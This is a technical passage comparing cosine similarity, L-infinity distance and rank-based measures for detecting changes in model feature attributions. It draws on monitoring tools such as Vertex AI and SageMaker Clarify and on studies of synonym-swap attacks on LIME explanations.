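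Monitoring of this kind is most useful where it takes a long time to learn whether a prediction was right. In fraud detection or lending this can take weeks or months, whereas attributions are available at once. The incident is good evidence that watching single features can catch a costly failure. However, Taly and Sato don't compare this approach with an overall measure, so there is no evidence here that an overall measure would have missed the failure. Losing an important feature could easily have lowered the cosine similarity as well.

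In September 2021 Google added attribution monitoring to Vertex AI, its platform for running machine-learning models. Customers can set a separate alert threshold for each feature's attribution, so one feature can trigger an alert by itself. The alert includes the feature's name, which in Taly and Sato's example is "cigsPerDay", the number of cigarettes a person smokes daily.

Google Cloud's documentation gives a default threshold of 0.3 for every feature. Its wording ties this figure to the distance between distributions of *input values*, though it is easy to misread as covering attributions too. The programming reference lists attribution thresholds separately and states no default for them. A newer version of the service, which Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring* describes as a preview, lets customers choose one attribution threshold for all features and override it for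 particular ones. Google Cloud's sample code uses 0.01 and 0.02, far below 0.3.

The alert rule resembles the L-infinity distance without measuring the distance between two explanations. Taly and Sato explain that the tool takes the absolute attributions of a feature, averages them over many predictions, and compares this average with the one from training or some other reference period. If aᵢ and a′ᵢ are the two averages for feature i and tᵢ is its threshold, the alarm goes off when

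|aᵢ − a′ᵢ| > tᵢ for any i

With the same threshold t for every feature, this happens exactly when the L-infinity distance between the two lists of averages exceeds t. Separate thresholds make the rule more flexible, much like Wicker and colleagues' separate tolerances. (Amazon's equivalent service compares rankings instead.)

Because the tool averages absolute values, it can miss the failure in the dilution example. If a feature's attribution flipped from 0.8 to −0.8 in every prediction, the average would be 0.8 both times and the tool would not raise an alert. Taly and Sato list other errors. The tool can raise an alert when changes in several features cancel out and the predictions hardly move. A model may also ignore a feature that it ought to use, in which case a change in that feature can ruin the model's accuracy without affecting any attribution. No measure of attribution shift, including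 cosine similarity, would detect this last failure.

Vertex AI does use the L-infinity distance by name, but Google Cloud's *ThresholdConfig* specifies it for distributions of categorical input features, not for attributions.

### What the maximum leaves out

The obvious objection to the L-infinity distance is that it ignores how many words' scores changed. In the earlier 1,000-word text, one word scores 0.8 and the rest score 0.1. If those 999 lower scores all drop to zero, the L-infinity distance is only 0.10, although the output has fallen by 99.9 and only one word still has a nonzero score. The cosine similarity, by contrast, is 0.25. Limiting the change in each word's score to ε still allows the total over n words to change by as much as n × ε, which is a weak guarantee for a long text.

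Computing the L-infinity distance requires the change in every word's attribution, so it takes almost no extra work to report how many words changed by more than some threshold. Reporting this count is sensible, but it is needed because the L-infinity distance isn't enough alone.

The L-infinity distance also depends on how finely the entries divide the text. If a model splits "high-spirited" into three tokens and each loses 0.2, the distance between the token scores is 0.2, but the word's contribution has fallen by 0.6. Adding up related scores before comparing them fixes this. Google Cloud recommends doing so for groups of features, such as a loan's grade, sub-grade and purpose in a lending model. Averaging the token scores, as Atmakuri and colleagues do when they choose which words to delete, would give 0.2 again, which no longer measures the change in the word's total contribution to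 the model's output.

Scale is a harder problem, because the L-infinity distance grows and shrinks with the model's raw scores, as in Joo and colleagues' example of a rescaled network. If the distance is 0.6 for one model and 0.3 for another, we therefore can't conclude that the first model's explanations are less stable.

When the model, output and baseline are fixed, sensitivity to scale is more of an advantage, because it makes the L-infinity distance reflect changes like the halving of every score in the film review. To compare different models, researchers can normalize the attributions first, as *FRInGe* (2026) does, but this removes their units.

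### Noise

A maximum is also vulnerable to noise, because one bad estimate can set it, and longer texts offer more chances of a bad estimate. Suppose that nothing relevant has changed and that the measured change in each of n words is a Gaussian error zᵢ with mean 0 and standard deviation s. Let M be the largest absolute error, which is also the L-infinity distance. For any t > 0,

exp(t × mean[M]) ≤ mean[exp(tM)] ≤ Σ mean[exp(tzᵢ) + exp(−tzᵢ)] = 2n × exp(t²s²/2)

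The first step holds because the exponential curve bends upwards. The second replaces the largest of 2n positive terms by their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

mean[M] ≤ ln(2n)/t + ts²/2

and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln(2n))/s, where it equals

s × √(2 ln(2n))

So the expected L-infinity distance from noise alone is at most about 2.4s for 10 words, 3.3s for 100 and 3.9s for 1,000. If the two explanations have independent errors, each with standard deviation σ, then s is 1.41σ. The bound holds even if the errors in different words are dependent, but they must be Gaussian. An explainer that occasionally produces extreme scores could have a much larger expected distance.

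A fixed threshold will therefore raise more false alarms on long texts than on short ones. But the bound rises by only about 60% when the text becomes a hundred times longer, while the typical Euclidean distance from the same noise rises tenfold, from about 3s to 32s.

Noise also affects cosine similarity. With s = 0.05, noise alone lowers it to about 0.90 in the 1,000-word text, and the flipped word alone lowers it to 0.88. These values are too close to distinguish a reversed explanation from a noisy one. The L-infinity distance would average at most 0.2 for the noise and would be 1.6 for the flip. It is better at detecting a change in one word when that word's attribution moves by much more than the noise.

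The L-infinity distance also identifies the word whose attribution changed most, so people can inspect it. Hwang and colleagues similarly average each feature's absolute change over all pairs of runs to identify the features that cause the instability. Repeating the comparison helps separate noise from real change, because the largest change will tend to fall on a different word each time if it is noise, but will stay on the same word if it is real.

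Averaging repeated runs reduces the noise. The mean of m independent runs has an error of s/√m, so three runs are enough to bring the bound for 1,000 words below the single-run bound for 10 words. Repeated runs can also supply the threshold, but they can take a long time. In one of Hwang and colleagues' set-ups, explaining each of 9,000 cases a single time took about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

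Another option is smoothing over nearby inputs, as Wang and Kong did for their guarantee. Sarpong and Commey cite Yeh and colleagues' result that smoothing lowers max-sensitivity and, under certain conditions, doesn't make attributions worse at predicting how the output responds to perturbations.

Less noise doesn't guarantee a better explanation, however. SHAP fills in absent features from a sample of background data. Hwang and colleagues found that replacing this sample with a few cluster centres made repeated runs agree more closely, but the resulting explanations could differ sharply from those computed with the full training data. Averaging more runs would estimate that difference more precisely without removing it.

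Alice's case also shows a limit of any measure based on the size of changes. When several features have nearly equal scores, tiny changes are enough to give her a different list of reasons. Hwang and colleagues found that the Euclidean distance between two runs can be small even when the leading feature has changed. They didn't test the L-infinity distance, but it can never exceed the Euclidean distance, so it would be small in those cases too.

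## The case for comparing word rankings instead

Cosine similarity and L-infinity distance both compare scores, but many readers see only a short list of the most important words. These readers consider the explanation changed if the list has changed, so for them both measures compare the wrong thing.

In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) replaced "gets" with "becomes" and "regularly" with "consistently" in a patient's description of a skin rash. The classifier still diagnosed peptic ulcers, but "joint", from the phrase "joint pain", fell from third place in the explanation to eleventh. A doctor who reads only the top ten words would no longer see it.

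A feature's rank can also matter legally. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares pairs of models that make the same prediction. A fairness audit will flag a logistic regression's income prediction if sex is among the top three features, but not the same prediction from a tree-based model where sex ranks fourth. Across 20 datasets, 76.8% of the pairs differed on at least one top-three feature, and 8.0% had no top-three feature in common.

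### What readers count as a change

The best evidence about practitioners comes from interviews with 25 data scientists who use explanations at work, reported in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022). Asked what makes two explanations of the same prediction disagree, 21 (84%) named a different set of top features, 19 (76%) a top feature with the opposite sign, and 18 (72%) a different order among the top features. Sixteen also check particular pairs, such as whether salary counts for more than credit score. The interviewees typically look at the top five to ten features.

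Hardly any interviewees judged disagreement by the scores themselves. Twenty-four of the 25 said that scores from different methods are not directly comparable, because LIME reports the coefficients of a simple model while SHAP divides up the output of the original one. That reason doesn't apply when one method explains one model before and after a small edit. Sarpong and Commey similarly distinguish differences between Integrated Gradients and SHAP from differences between two runs of Integrated Gradients with identical settings. The interviews are therefore good evidence about comparing methods, but weaker evidence about attribution shifts.

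The interviews also only partly support using rankings. Most rank measures sort words by the size of their scores and ignore the sign, which three-quarters of the interviewees wanted to know. Cosine similarity does take changes of sign into account.

Many tools colour the words in the text instead of listing them, so factors other than the score can affect how important a word looks. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) tested factors such as word length, hypothesizing that longer words draw more attention because their coloured area is larger. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced significant effects of word length and capitalization with different texts and a different attribution method. The effects appeared even when the scores were random. If "film" and "unforgettable" swap scores, readers may notice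 the change more or less than any rank measure would suggest.

No study seems to have tested cosine similarity or the L-infinity distance against people's judgement of how far an explanation has changed. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of explanations as bar charts, and in 68% of the responses people said that the pair mostly or completely disagreed, but they did not check which measure best predicted those answers. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) examined a related kind of explanation, which tells people what would have to be different for the model to decide otherwise. The standard metrics correlated only weakly with people's ratings, and combining more metrics did not reliably help, which suggests caution about all the candidate measures here.

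### Five ways to compare two lists

Change C to the film review, which moved every score by 0.3, can illustrate the main rank measures. The words, sorted by size, were originally in the order brilliant, funny, warm, little, film, with "little" placed before "film" to break a tie. After the change, the order is funny, brilliant, little, film, warm.

Top-k overlap is the share of the top k words that the two lists have in common. The Jaccard index is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both lists. Kendall's tau is defined as before. Spearman's footrule adds up how many places each word moves. Dividing this total by its maximum for n words, n²/2 rounded down, and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity.

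Rank-biased overlap (RBO) gives more weight to the top of the list. Let A₁ be the overlap of the top words, A₂ the overlap of the top two, and so on. Then

RBO = (1 − p) × (A₁ + pA₂ + p²A₃ + … + pⁿ⁻¹Aₙ) + pⁿAₙ

where p lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller p puts more weight on the top. In the example the overlaps are 0, 1, 0.67, 0.75 and 1.

| Measure | Calculation for change C | Similarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
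| Top-3 overlap | 2 of 3 words in common | 0.67 |
| Jaccard index of the top 3 | 2 shared words, 4 different words | 0.50 |
| Kendall's tau | (7 pairs kept − 3 reversed) / 10 | 0.40 |
| Spearman's footrule | 6 places moved, 12 possible | 0.50 |
| RBO, p = 0.5 | A₁ carries half the weight | 0.44 |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | A₁ carries a tenth of the weight | 0.85 |

Comparing rankings thus leaves many choices open. Even with RBO alone, the same pair of lists scores 0.44 or 0.85, depending on how much weight the chosen p gives the top word.

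Burger, Chen and Le chose RBO for their attacks after listing four things a measure should do: give higher places more influence, account for the words' scores, compare lists with different words, and compare lists of different lengths. They rejected distances such as L2 (Euclidean) because these ignore order and can't handle lists of different lengths. They credit RBO with all four properties, but its formula doesn't use the scores. Its weights depend only on position, so a word in first place counts the same whether it leads by 0.01 or by 10.

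### How much the choice changes the verdict

Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, measured how much conclusions about LIME's stability depend on the rank measure. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, on two datasets: tweets labelled for gender bias, averaging 11 words, and patients' descriptions of symptoms, averaging 29. An attack replaces one word at a time with a near-synonym, choosing the replacement that most lowers the similarity between the LIME explanations of the original and altered texts without changing the predicted class. The attack succeeds if the similarity falls below a threshold.

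The experiments covered nine measures: RBO with three values of p, and the Jaccard index, Kendall's tau and Spearman's footrule, each in a plain version and a version that gives important words more weight. Each combination of measure, dataset and threshold was tested with a batch of 50 attacks. A third dataset, of long film reviews, was left out because it would have taken about 125 days on one graphics processor. The table gives the success rates on the symptoms data.

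| Measure | 30% threshold | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Kendall" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| "Kendall", weighted | 42% | 48% | 72% | 84% |
| Jaccard | 6% | 52% | 98% | 100% |
| Jaccard, weighted | 0% | 0% | 2% | 14% |
| Spearman's footrule | 18% | 58% | 92% | 100% |
| Spearman's footrule, weighted | 4% | 28% | 60% | 94% |
| RBO, p = 0.5 | 6% | 18% | 24% | 24% |
| RBO, p = 0.7 | 2% | 4% | 20% | 30% |
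| RBO, p = 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 8% | 28% |

At the 50% threshold, LIME looks highly unstable by Kendall (100%) or Jaccard (98%), but fairly stable by RBO with p = 0.9 (8%) or weighted Jaccard (2%). The results for the tweets were similar, at 100%, 88%, 7% and 0% respectively. Burger and colleagues conclude that Kendall and plain Jaccard are too sensitive for this purpose and that RBO is a good compromise.

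The experiment shows that a success rate means little unless the measure is named. It is less convincing as a ranking of the measures, because a similarity of 50% represents a different amount of change on each scale. A Jaccard index of 0.5 means that a third of the words in each list are missing from the other, while RBO with p = 0.5 can fall to about 0.5 when only the top word changes. Jaccard would look less sensitive with a stricter threshold, since its success rate at 30% is only 6%. Small differences in success rate are also weak evidence in batches of 50, where 8% is four attacks and 2% is one.

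A more basic problem with the Kendall figures is that the formula Burger and colleagues print counts the positions at which the two lists hold different words, whereas Kendall's tau counts the pairs of words that reverse their order. Krishna and colleagues define nearly the same position-based measure for the top k features and call it rank agreement. Counting positions can give a very different result from tau. If the last word in a list of ten jumps to the top, every other word moves down one place, so no position matches and the similarity is 0. But 36 of the 45 pairs keep their order, so tau is 0.6. The 100% success rates are therefore evidence against counting positions, not against Kendall's tau.

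Neither cosine similarity nor the L-infinity distance was among the nine measures, but an example from Burger and colleagues includes enough data to calculate both. In it, a patient complains of heartburn, and the attack changes "lot" to "lots" in one place and "vomit" to "puked". The table lists the six highest scores before and after the attack, pairs "vomit" with "puked", and enters 0 for a word missing from one of the lists.

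| Word | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| heartburn | 1.77 | 2.16 |
| eat | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| vomit / puked | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| choking | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| feel | 0.17 | 0 |
| lot | 0.15 | 0 |
| like | 0 | 0.11 |
| pain | 0 | 0.09 |

The cosine similarity is about 0.98, and the L-infinity distance is 0.39, which is the increase in the score for "heartburn". Scoring words outside the top six as zero is a simplification, but they can't have scored more than the sixth word, so their true values would hardly change the result. For the same pair, Burger and colleagues report a "Kendall" similarity of 0.10 and an RBO of 0.75 with p = 0.5.

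Most people would prefer the cosine similarity here, because "heartburn" dominates both explanations. The actual Kendall's tau for the four words on both lists is 0, because "eat", "vomit" and "choking" reversed their order. But after the change those three words score 0.33, 0.34 and 0.35, so a shift of 0.02 could restore their original order.

Sometimes a low rank similarity does reflect a large change. *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates* (Burger, Walter and Le, 2024) gives the example of a dog owner who mentions playing tennis. Changing "play" to "toy" moves "tennis" from seventh place, with a score of 0.04, to first place, with a score of 3.04. RBO with p = 0.5 falls to 0.29. Over the eight words listed, the cosine similarity is 0.77 and the L-infinity distance is 3.00, so all three measures show the change. Counting matching positions hardly separates this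 case from the heartburn example, because one position in eight matches here and one in six matches there.

In their 2023 paper, Burger, Chen and Le compared RBO with L2, a distance between scores, by using each to choose the replacements in the same attack. RBO generally produced larger changes, moving the top words 22% further on average. But they judged the outcome only by changes in ranking, which favours a search that aims at rankings. Even so, on the tweets with DistilBERT, L2 moved the top words slightly further than RBO did (2.06 places against 2.02) and removed more of them from the top of the list.

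### Counting a synonym as the same word

Replacing a word makes lists harder to compare. If "puked" replaces "vomit", then "vomit" can't appear in the second explanation, so the Jaccard index treats the two as unrelated words even if their scores are identical.

*Quantifying True Robustness* (Burger, 2025) corrects for this with synonymity weighting, which gives partial credit for a replacement according to how close it is in meaning to the original. Suppose an attack replaces all three words in a list with words whose similarities to the originals are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The plain Jaccard index is 0. The weighted version divides the sum of the similarities, 1.8, by the six different words, giving 0.3. If each word and its replacement count as one entry, the divisor is three and the result is 0.6.

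Burger took the similarities from word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place words with related uses close together. On the symptoms data at the 50% threshold, the weighting cut the success rate from 98% to 8% as measured by Jaccard, and from 92% to 0% by the footrule. The success rate fell only from 100% to 96% by "Kendall", and stayed at 24% by RBO with p = 0.5.

Part of the large drop for Jaccard probably comes from how the test worked. The attacks used the unweighted measure and only had to get below its threshold. Their average Jaccard similarity was 0.47, just below the threshold, and the weighting raised it to 0.57, just above. An attack that used the weighted measure from the start might have kept replacing words until it succeeded. Burger acknowledges that the weighting was applied only afterwards, because repeating the attacks would have taken more than another month of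 computing.

The size of the correction also depends on what counts as a synonym. Averaged over the four thresholds, the success rate by Jaccard on the symptoms data fell from 64% to 8% with the original word vectors and to 7% with another set. With WordNet, a thesaurus-like database in which two words are either synonyms or not, it fell only to 28%. Word vectors tend to give even unrelated words some similarity, as Burger notes, so they may make the correction too large.

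When every replacement is one word for one word, cosine similarity and the L-infinity distance avoid the difficulty of deciding how synonymous the two words are. If "puked" replaces "vomit", its attribution goes in the vector entry that "vomit" had.

### Amazon's ranking alert

Google's Vertex AI raises alerts about single features' scores, while Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, a tool for checking deployed models, raises them about the features' order. It uses normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), a score that search engineers use to judge the order of results. If fᵢ is the feature in place i in the training data, f′ᵢ the feature in place i in the live data, and a(f) the attribution of feature f in training, then

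nDCG = [Σ a(f′ᵢ) / log₂(i + 1)] / [Σ a(fᵢ) / log₂(i + 1)]

nDCG sums the features' training attributions in their new order, giving less weight to lower places. The score is 1 if the order stays the same. AWS chose nDCG so that when two features fall by the same number of places, the one with the higher training attribution affects the score more. Using the training attributions also means that swapping two features with almost equal values hardly changes the score.

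In the college-admissions example, the order reverses from SAT score, grade average and class rank, to class rank, grade average and SAT score. The numerator is 0.05/1 + 0.50/1.58 + 0.70/2 = 0.715 and the denominator is 1.040, so nDCG is 0.69, which is below the 0.90 threshold for a Clarify alert. The shift is also large by the other two measures, with a cosine similarity of 0.32 and an L-infinity distance of 0.65.

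An nDCG of 0.69 is the lowest value that these three training scores allow. The usable scale therefore runs from 0.69 to 1, which makes a cut-off of 0.90 more lenient than it would be on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the SAT score's attribution fell from 0.70 to 0.06 while the other two stayed at 0.50 and 0.05. The SAT score would drop only to second place, and nDCG would be 0.93, which is too high to trigger an alert. The L-infinity distance would be 0.64, almost the same as in the full reversal, and the cosine similarity would be 0.68.

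The live attributions affect nDCG only through their order, so it can't detect the collapse. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021), Amazon's paper on the monitoring service that includes the alert, already used the 0.90 cut-off. The service closed to new customers on 30 July 2026, but existing customers can still use it.

### Near-ties and unchanged orders

The usual objection to rank measures is that they react to trivial differences. Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, illustrate this with the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." One explanation gives the first six words scores rising from 0.01 to 0.06 and gives "great" 1.00. Another gives the first six words the same scores in reverse order and gives "great" 0.80. A reader would conclude from either explanation that "great" decided the prediction. Kendall's tau is −0.43 because 15 of the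 21 word pairs change order, but the cosine similarity is 0.995 and the L-infinity distance is 0.20.

RBO does better because "great" ranks first in both lists, but with p = 0.5 it is still only 0.73. Even researchers who work with rankings are careful with near-ties. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) averages the ranks of image regions but does not rank the averages again, partly because doing so could exaggerate small changes between nearly tied regions.

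Jukić and colleagues recommend Pearson correlation instead, and report that it showed higher agreement between attribution methods than Kendall's tau did on four text datasets. Higher agreement alone does not show that Pearson correlation is the better measure. For two sets of scores with a joint Gaussian distribution, tau equals (2/π) × arcsin(r), where r is the Pearson correlation, so tau is nearly always closer to zero. On film reviews, one pair of methods had a Pearson correlation of 0.60 and a tau of 0.28. The formula would give a tau of 0.41, so the difference in scale accounts for more than half of the gap. Swaps among unimportant words may account for some of the rest.

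Hwang and colleagues provide the best evidence on the other side. They reran SHAP on a large dataset of loan applicants and compared each measure with its value for partly random explanations. Practically no pair of runs exceeded this reference by Euclidean distance, but between 10% and 65% did by the Jaccard distance of the top three features, depending on the model and the sampling method. They accept that close scores can produce such swaps. But for one neural network the leading feature differed in 42.9% of pairs, so the changes were not confined to the bottom of the list. If a bank tells each applicant only the main reason for a rejection, that instability matters however close the scores were, though one could equally blame the bank for presenting a near-tie as a single reason.

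Rank measures can also miss large changes, including the sign reversals discussed earlier. Krishna and colleagues' sign agreement would detect those reversals, because it counts only the top features that two explanations share and that have the same sign in both.

Comparing rankings and signs would not catch a change that preserves both. Suppose "brilliant" falls from 0.80 to 0.45 and nothing else moves. "Brilliant" still ranks above "funny", at 0.40, so every rank measure remains at 1, although the L-infinity distance is 0.35 and the model's output has fallen by the same amount. If "brilliant" then falls another 0.06, to 0.39, "funny" ranks first and the rank measures fall below 1, after most of the drop in "brilliant" has happened.

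## Why the two measures disagree

Cosine similarity and L-infinity distance differ on whether the overall strength of an explanation counts and whether one large change is worse than many small ones. The three changes to the film review mix these two differences together, but rescaling the vectors separates them.

### Strength and spread

Suppose we divide every attribution vector by its Euclidean length, so that all of them have length 1. This leaves the cosine similarity alone but changes the L-infinity distance:

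| Change | Cosine similarity | L-infinity, original scores | L-infinity, length 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: every score halves | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0 |
| B: only "brilliant" drops | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| C: every word moves by 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The two measures no longer disagree about change A, so their disagreement was entirely about strength. Which measure was right depends on what the vector's length means. *Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres* (2026) warns against discarding length when it encodes something important, such as confidence. Length does encode something important in Integrated Gradients, because halving every score halves the output's distance from the baseline.

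The two measures still rank B and C differently after rescaling, so strength can't be the reason. Cosine similarity makes C the larger change, while L-infinity distance makes B the larger. In the rescaled vectors, B lowers the attribution for "brilliant" by 0.47 and raises the one for "funny" by 0.35, while those for the other words change by less than 0.2. In C, the attributions for all five words change by between 0.29 and 0.35. The squared changes add up to 0.39 for B and 0.50 for C, so C is larger in total even though its largest single change is smaller than B's.

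### How tightly one measure limits the other

Let u and v be the two vectors after rescaling. Multiplying out the squared Euclidean distance between them gives

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2(u₁v₁ + … + uₙvₙ) = 2(1 − cos)

because both lengths are 1 and the sum of products is then the cosine similarity. Bensmail uses this identity to treat cosine distance as half a squared Euclidean distance.

Now let m be the largest absolute change in any entry. The sum of the squared changes is at least m², since it includes the largest one, and at most n × m², since none of the n changes exceeds m. Combining this with the identity gives

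√(2(1 − cos)/n) ≤ L∞(u, v) ≤ √(2(1 − cos))

For a 100-word text with a cosine similarity of 0.9, the L-infinity distance can be anything from 0.045 to 0.447. For a text of n words, the upper limit is √n times the lower one, which is a factor of about 2 for five words and 32 for a thousand. Cosine similarity is therefore less informative about the largest change when the text is longer.

To reach the upper limit, only one word may change. Its score must then switch sign, because any other change to a single entry would alter the vector's length. The lower limit requires every word to move by the same amount, up or down. Four words with equal scores can do either:

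| From (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) to | Cosine similarity | L-infinity distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the last row, the explanation collapses onto one word. That word gains 0.5 and each of the other three loses 0.5, so by L-infinity the change is spread as evenly as possible, even though most people would describe it as very concentrated.

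A small L-infinity distance doesn't guarantee a high cosine similarity. Suppose 100 words each score 0.1, and the model then changes to rely on only 25 of them, which now score 0.2 while the rest score 0. Every score has changed by 0.1, so the L-infinity distance is 0.1, but the cosine similarity is 0.50.

### A floor under the cosine similarity

If we leave the vectors at their original size, cosine similarity puts no upper limit on the L-infinity distance at all. Multiplying E′ by ten makes every score far larger and leaves the angle alone. A limit in the opposite direction does exist. In their 2023 paper, Wang and Kong show that if the Euclidean distance between E and E′ is at most T, and T is smaller than the length of E, then

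cos(E, E′) ≥ √(1 − (T/‖E‖)²)

The formula follows from treating E and E′ as arrows from the origin. The tip of E′ lies in a ball of radius T around the tip of E. The angle between E and E′ is largest when E′ is tangent to this ball. The ball's radius then meets E′ at a right angle, so the sine of the largest angle is T/‖E‖.

| Change | Euclidean distance T | Lowest possible cosine | Actual cosine |
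| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.46 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

The formula also converts an L-infinity distance into a floor, because T can't exceed √n times the largest change. Let q = ‖E‖/√n, the root-mean-square score, which is a kind of typical score. As long as L∞ is smaller than q,

cos(E, E′) ≥ √(1 − (L∞/q)²)

For the film review, q is 0.41, so if no score moves by more than 0.15, the cosine similarity is at least 0.93. Change B moves "brilliant" by 0.60, which is more than q, so the formula gives no lower bound on the cosine similarity. The formula also implies that if the cosine similarity is 0.80, at least one word's score has moved by about 0.25 or more.

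Knowing how the measures are related helps to spot redundant criteria. *XU-RS* checks its attributions by recomputing them with different random seeds and sample counts, and requires a median cosine similarity of at least 0.99 and a median relative Euclidean distance of at most 0.10. For any single pair of vectors, the cosine requirement is redundant, because a relative distance of at most 0.10 implies a cosine similarity of at least about 0.995.

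The floor is a worst case, and random changes usually turn the vector less. In high dimensions, random noise is nearly at right angles to any given vector. *Just Noticeable Difference Modeling for Deep Visual Features* (2026), which studies distortions in the internal features of image models, gives the cosine similarity in that case as about

1/√(1 + r²)

where r is the length of the change divided by the length of the original vector. For r = 0.5 this is 0.89, compared with a floor of 0.87. The formula also exposes a weakness of cosine similarity for very large shifts. When r doubles from 5 to 10, the cosine similarity falls only from 0.20 to 0.10, while the L-infinity distance doubles if every change doubles.

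### Covering every perturbation

So far the floor applies to two vectors already computed. Wang and Kong's upper bound gives a value of T that covers every perturbation up to a given size, including untested ones.

Under their linear assumption, a perturbation δ shifts the attribution vector by Hδ, where H is a matrix of rates of change. The constant in the bound is the most that H can stretch any vector, a number called its largest singular value, ξ. For perturbations of length ε or less, this gives

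T = ξ × ε

Substituting this T into the lower bound gives a guaranteed minimum cosine similarity. T is also an upper bound on the L-infinity distance, because no single score can change by more than the whole vector does.

An attacker usually has to leave the prediction unchanged, but this constraint doesn't lower T, at least against the runner-up class, which is the only rival that Wang and Kong consider. Two opposite perturbations both reach the maximum, and if one pushes the input towards the runner-up class, the other pushes it away.

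The bound is much tighter in some cases than in others. For a CIFAR-10 model trained with TRADES and the cosine penalty, attacks of length 0.1 turned the attribution vector by 1.8 degrees on average, and the bound was 3.8 degrees. For one MNIST model, attacks that could change every pixel by 0.05 turned it by 13 degrees on average, and the bound was 64 degrees. The exact maximum is too hard to compute when each pixel is limited separately, so Wang and Kong use a looser formula for those attacks.

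The linear assumption also fails sometimes. When the perturbation's length was limited, up to 6.2% of a model's attacked attributions fell outside T. Wang and Kong multiply T by a correction factor, and the corrected bound held in every attack. However, they measure that factor only in the direction that is worst under the linear theory, so the corrected bound is estimated rather than proven. The assumption is even more doubtful for text, because a synonym swap replaces a word's whole embedding, which may not be a small step.

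In 2024, Wang and Kong criticised their own earlier "strict assumptions" and switched to averaging attributions over nearby inputs, which doesn't require linearity. The resulting guarantee wrongly treats a change at right angles to the vector as the worst case. Using the grazing direction instead lowers a guaranteed cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.87, and one of 0.80 to 0.66, so the error matters more than a small example suggests.

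The published lower bounds on cosine similarity for MNIST range from 0.30 to 0.64. The formula gives values below 0.71 only when the largest possible change is longer than the averaged attribution vector. A change that long could turn the vector in any direction, including the opposite one, so limiting its size doesn't limit the angle. None of the 200,000 attacked images in each MNIST setting produced a similarity below the published bound, so the averaged attributions may well be stable in practice, but the proof doesn't establish that.

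### When the top word must stay on top

A reader who looks only at the most important word may not care about the exact angle or distance, as long as that word stays ranked first. A small enough shift under either measure guarantees that it does.

The top word must stay on top if the L-infinity distance is less than half the gap between the two highest scores. For example, "brilliant" has the highest score, 0.8, and "funny" has the second highest, 0.4. If every score moves by less than 0.2, "brilliant" stays above 0.6 and all the other words stay below 0.6.

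For cosine similarity, we need the smallest rotation of the attribution vector that makes another word's score equal to the top word's. To find it, we replace the two highest scores with their average and keep the others unchanged, which gives (0.6, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1) for the film review.

Scale E to length 1 and let g be the gap between its two highest scores. Each of them moves by g/2 to reach the tie, so the Euclidean distance to the tie is √(2 × (g/2)²) = g/√2. This is the sine of the angle between E and the tied vector, and the top word must therefore stay on top if

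cos(E, E′) > √(1 − g²/2)

In the example g = 0.4/0.927 = 0.431, and the threshold is 0.952, or an angle of about 18 degrees.

The tied vector (0.6, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1) sits exactly on both thresholds, with an L-infinity distance of 0.20 and a cosine similarity of 0.952. Elsewhere the two tests can give different answers:

| E′ | L-infinity distance | Cosine similarity | Guarantee from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
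| (0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.40 | 1.00 | cosine similarity only |
| (0.61, 0.59, 0.39, 0.29, 0.29) | 0.19 | 0.91 | L-infinity only |
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.3) | 0.30 | 0.90 | neither |

"Brilliant" stays the top word in all three rows. Change A, in the first row, has twice the permitted L-infinity distance but reorders nothing, so passing a test is sufficient but not necessary for the top word to stay the same. Passing either test is enough, so it makes sense to compute both measures. If both tests fail, the only way to find out whether the top word changed is to compare the top words in the two vectors.

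The cosine threshold becomes stricter in longer texts because cosine similarity dilutes the effect of one word. Suppose the top word scores 0.8 and every other word scores 0.1. The L-infinity threshold is 0.35 for any text length, but the cosine threshold is 0.82 for 10 words and 0.988 for 1,000. A cosine similarity of 0.95 would therefore guarantee that the top word still ranks first in the short text, but not in the long one.

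Some systems use the top K items rather than the top one. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) scores the sentences or paragraphs in a language model's context and mainly keeps the K highest. The same two arguments apply to which items are in the top K, with the gap between places K and K + 1 replacing the gap between the top two. For the film review's top three words, that gap is 0.1. The L-infinity distance would have to be below 0.05, or the cosine similarity above 0.997, to guarantee that no other word enters the top three.

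### Ways to rescale, and what they lose

Dividing by Euclidean length is convenient because it links L-infinity distance to cosine similarity, but researchers also divide by the largest score, by the sum of the absolute scores, or by the model's output relative to the baseline. The table gives the L-infinity distance for the three changes to the film review under each of these four choices.

| Both vectors divided by their own | A | B | C |
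| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (original scores) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Euclidean length | 0 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Largest absolute score | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sum of absolute scores | 0 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Output relative to baseline | 0 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

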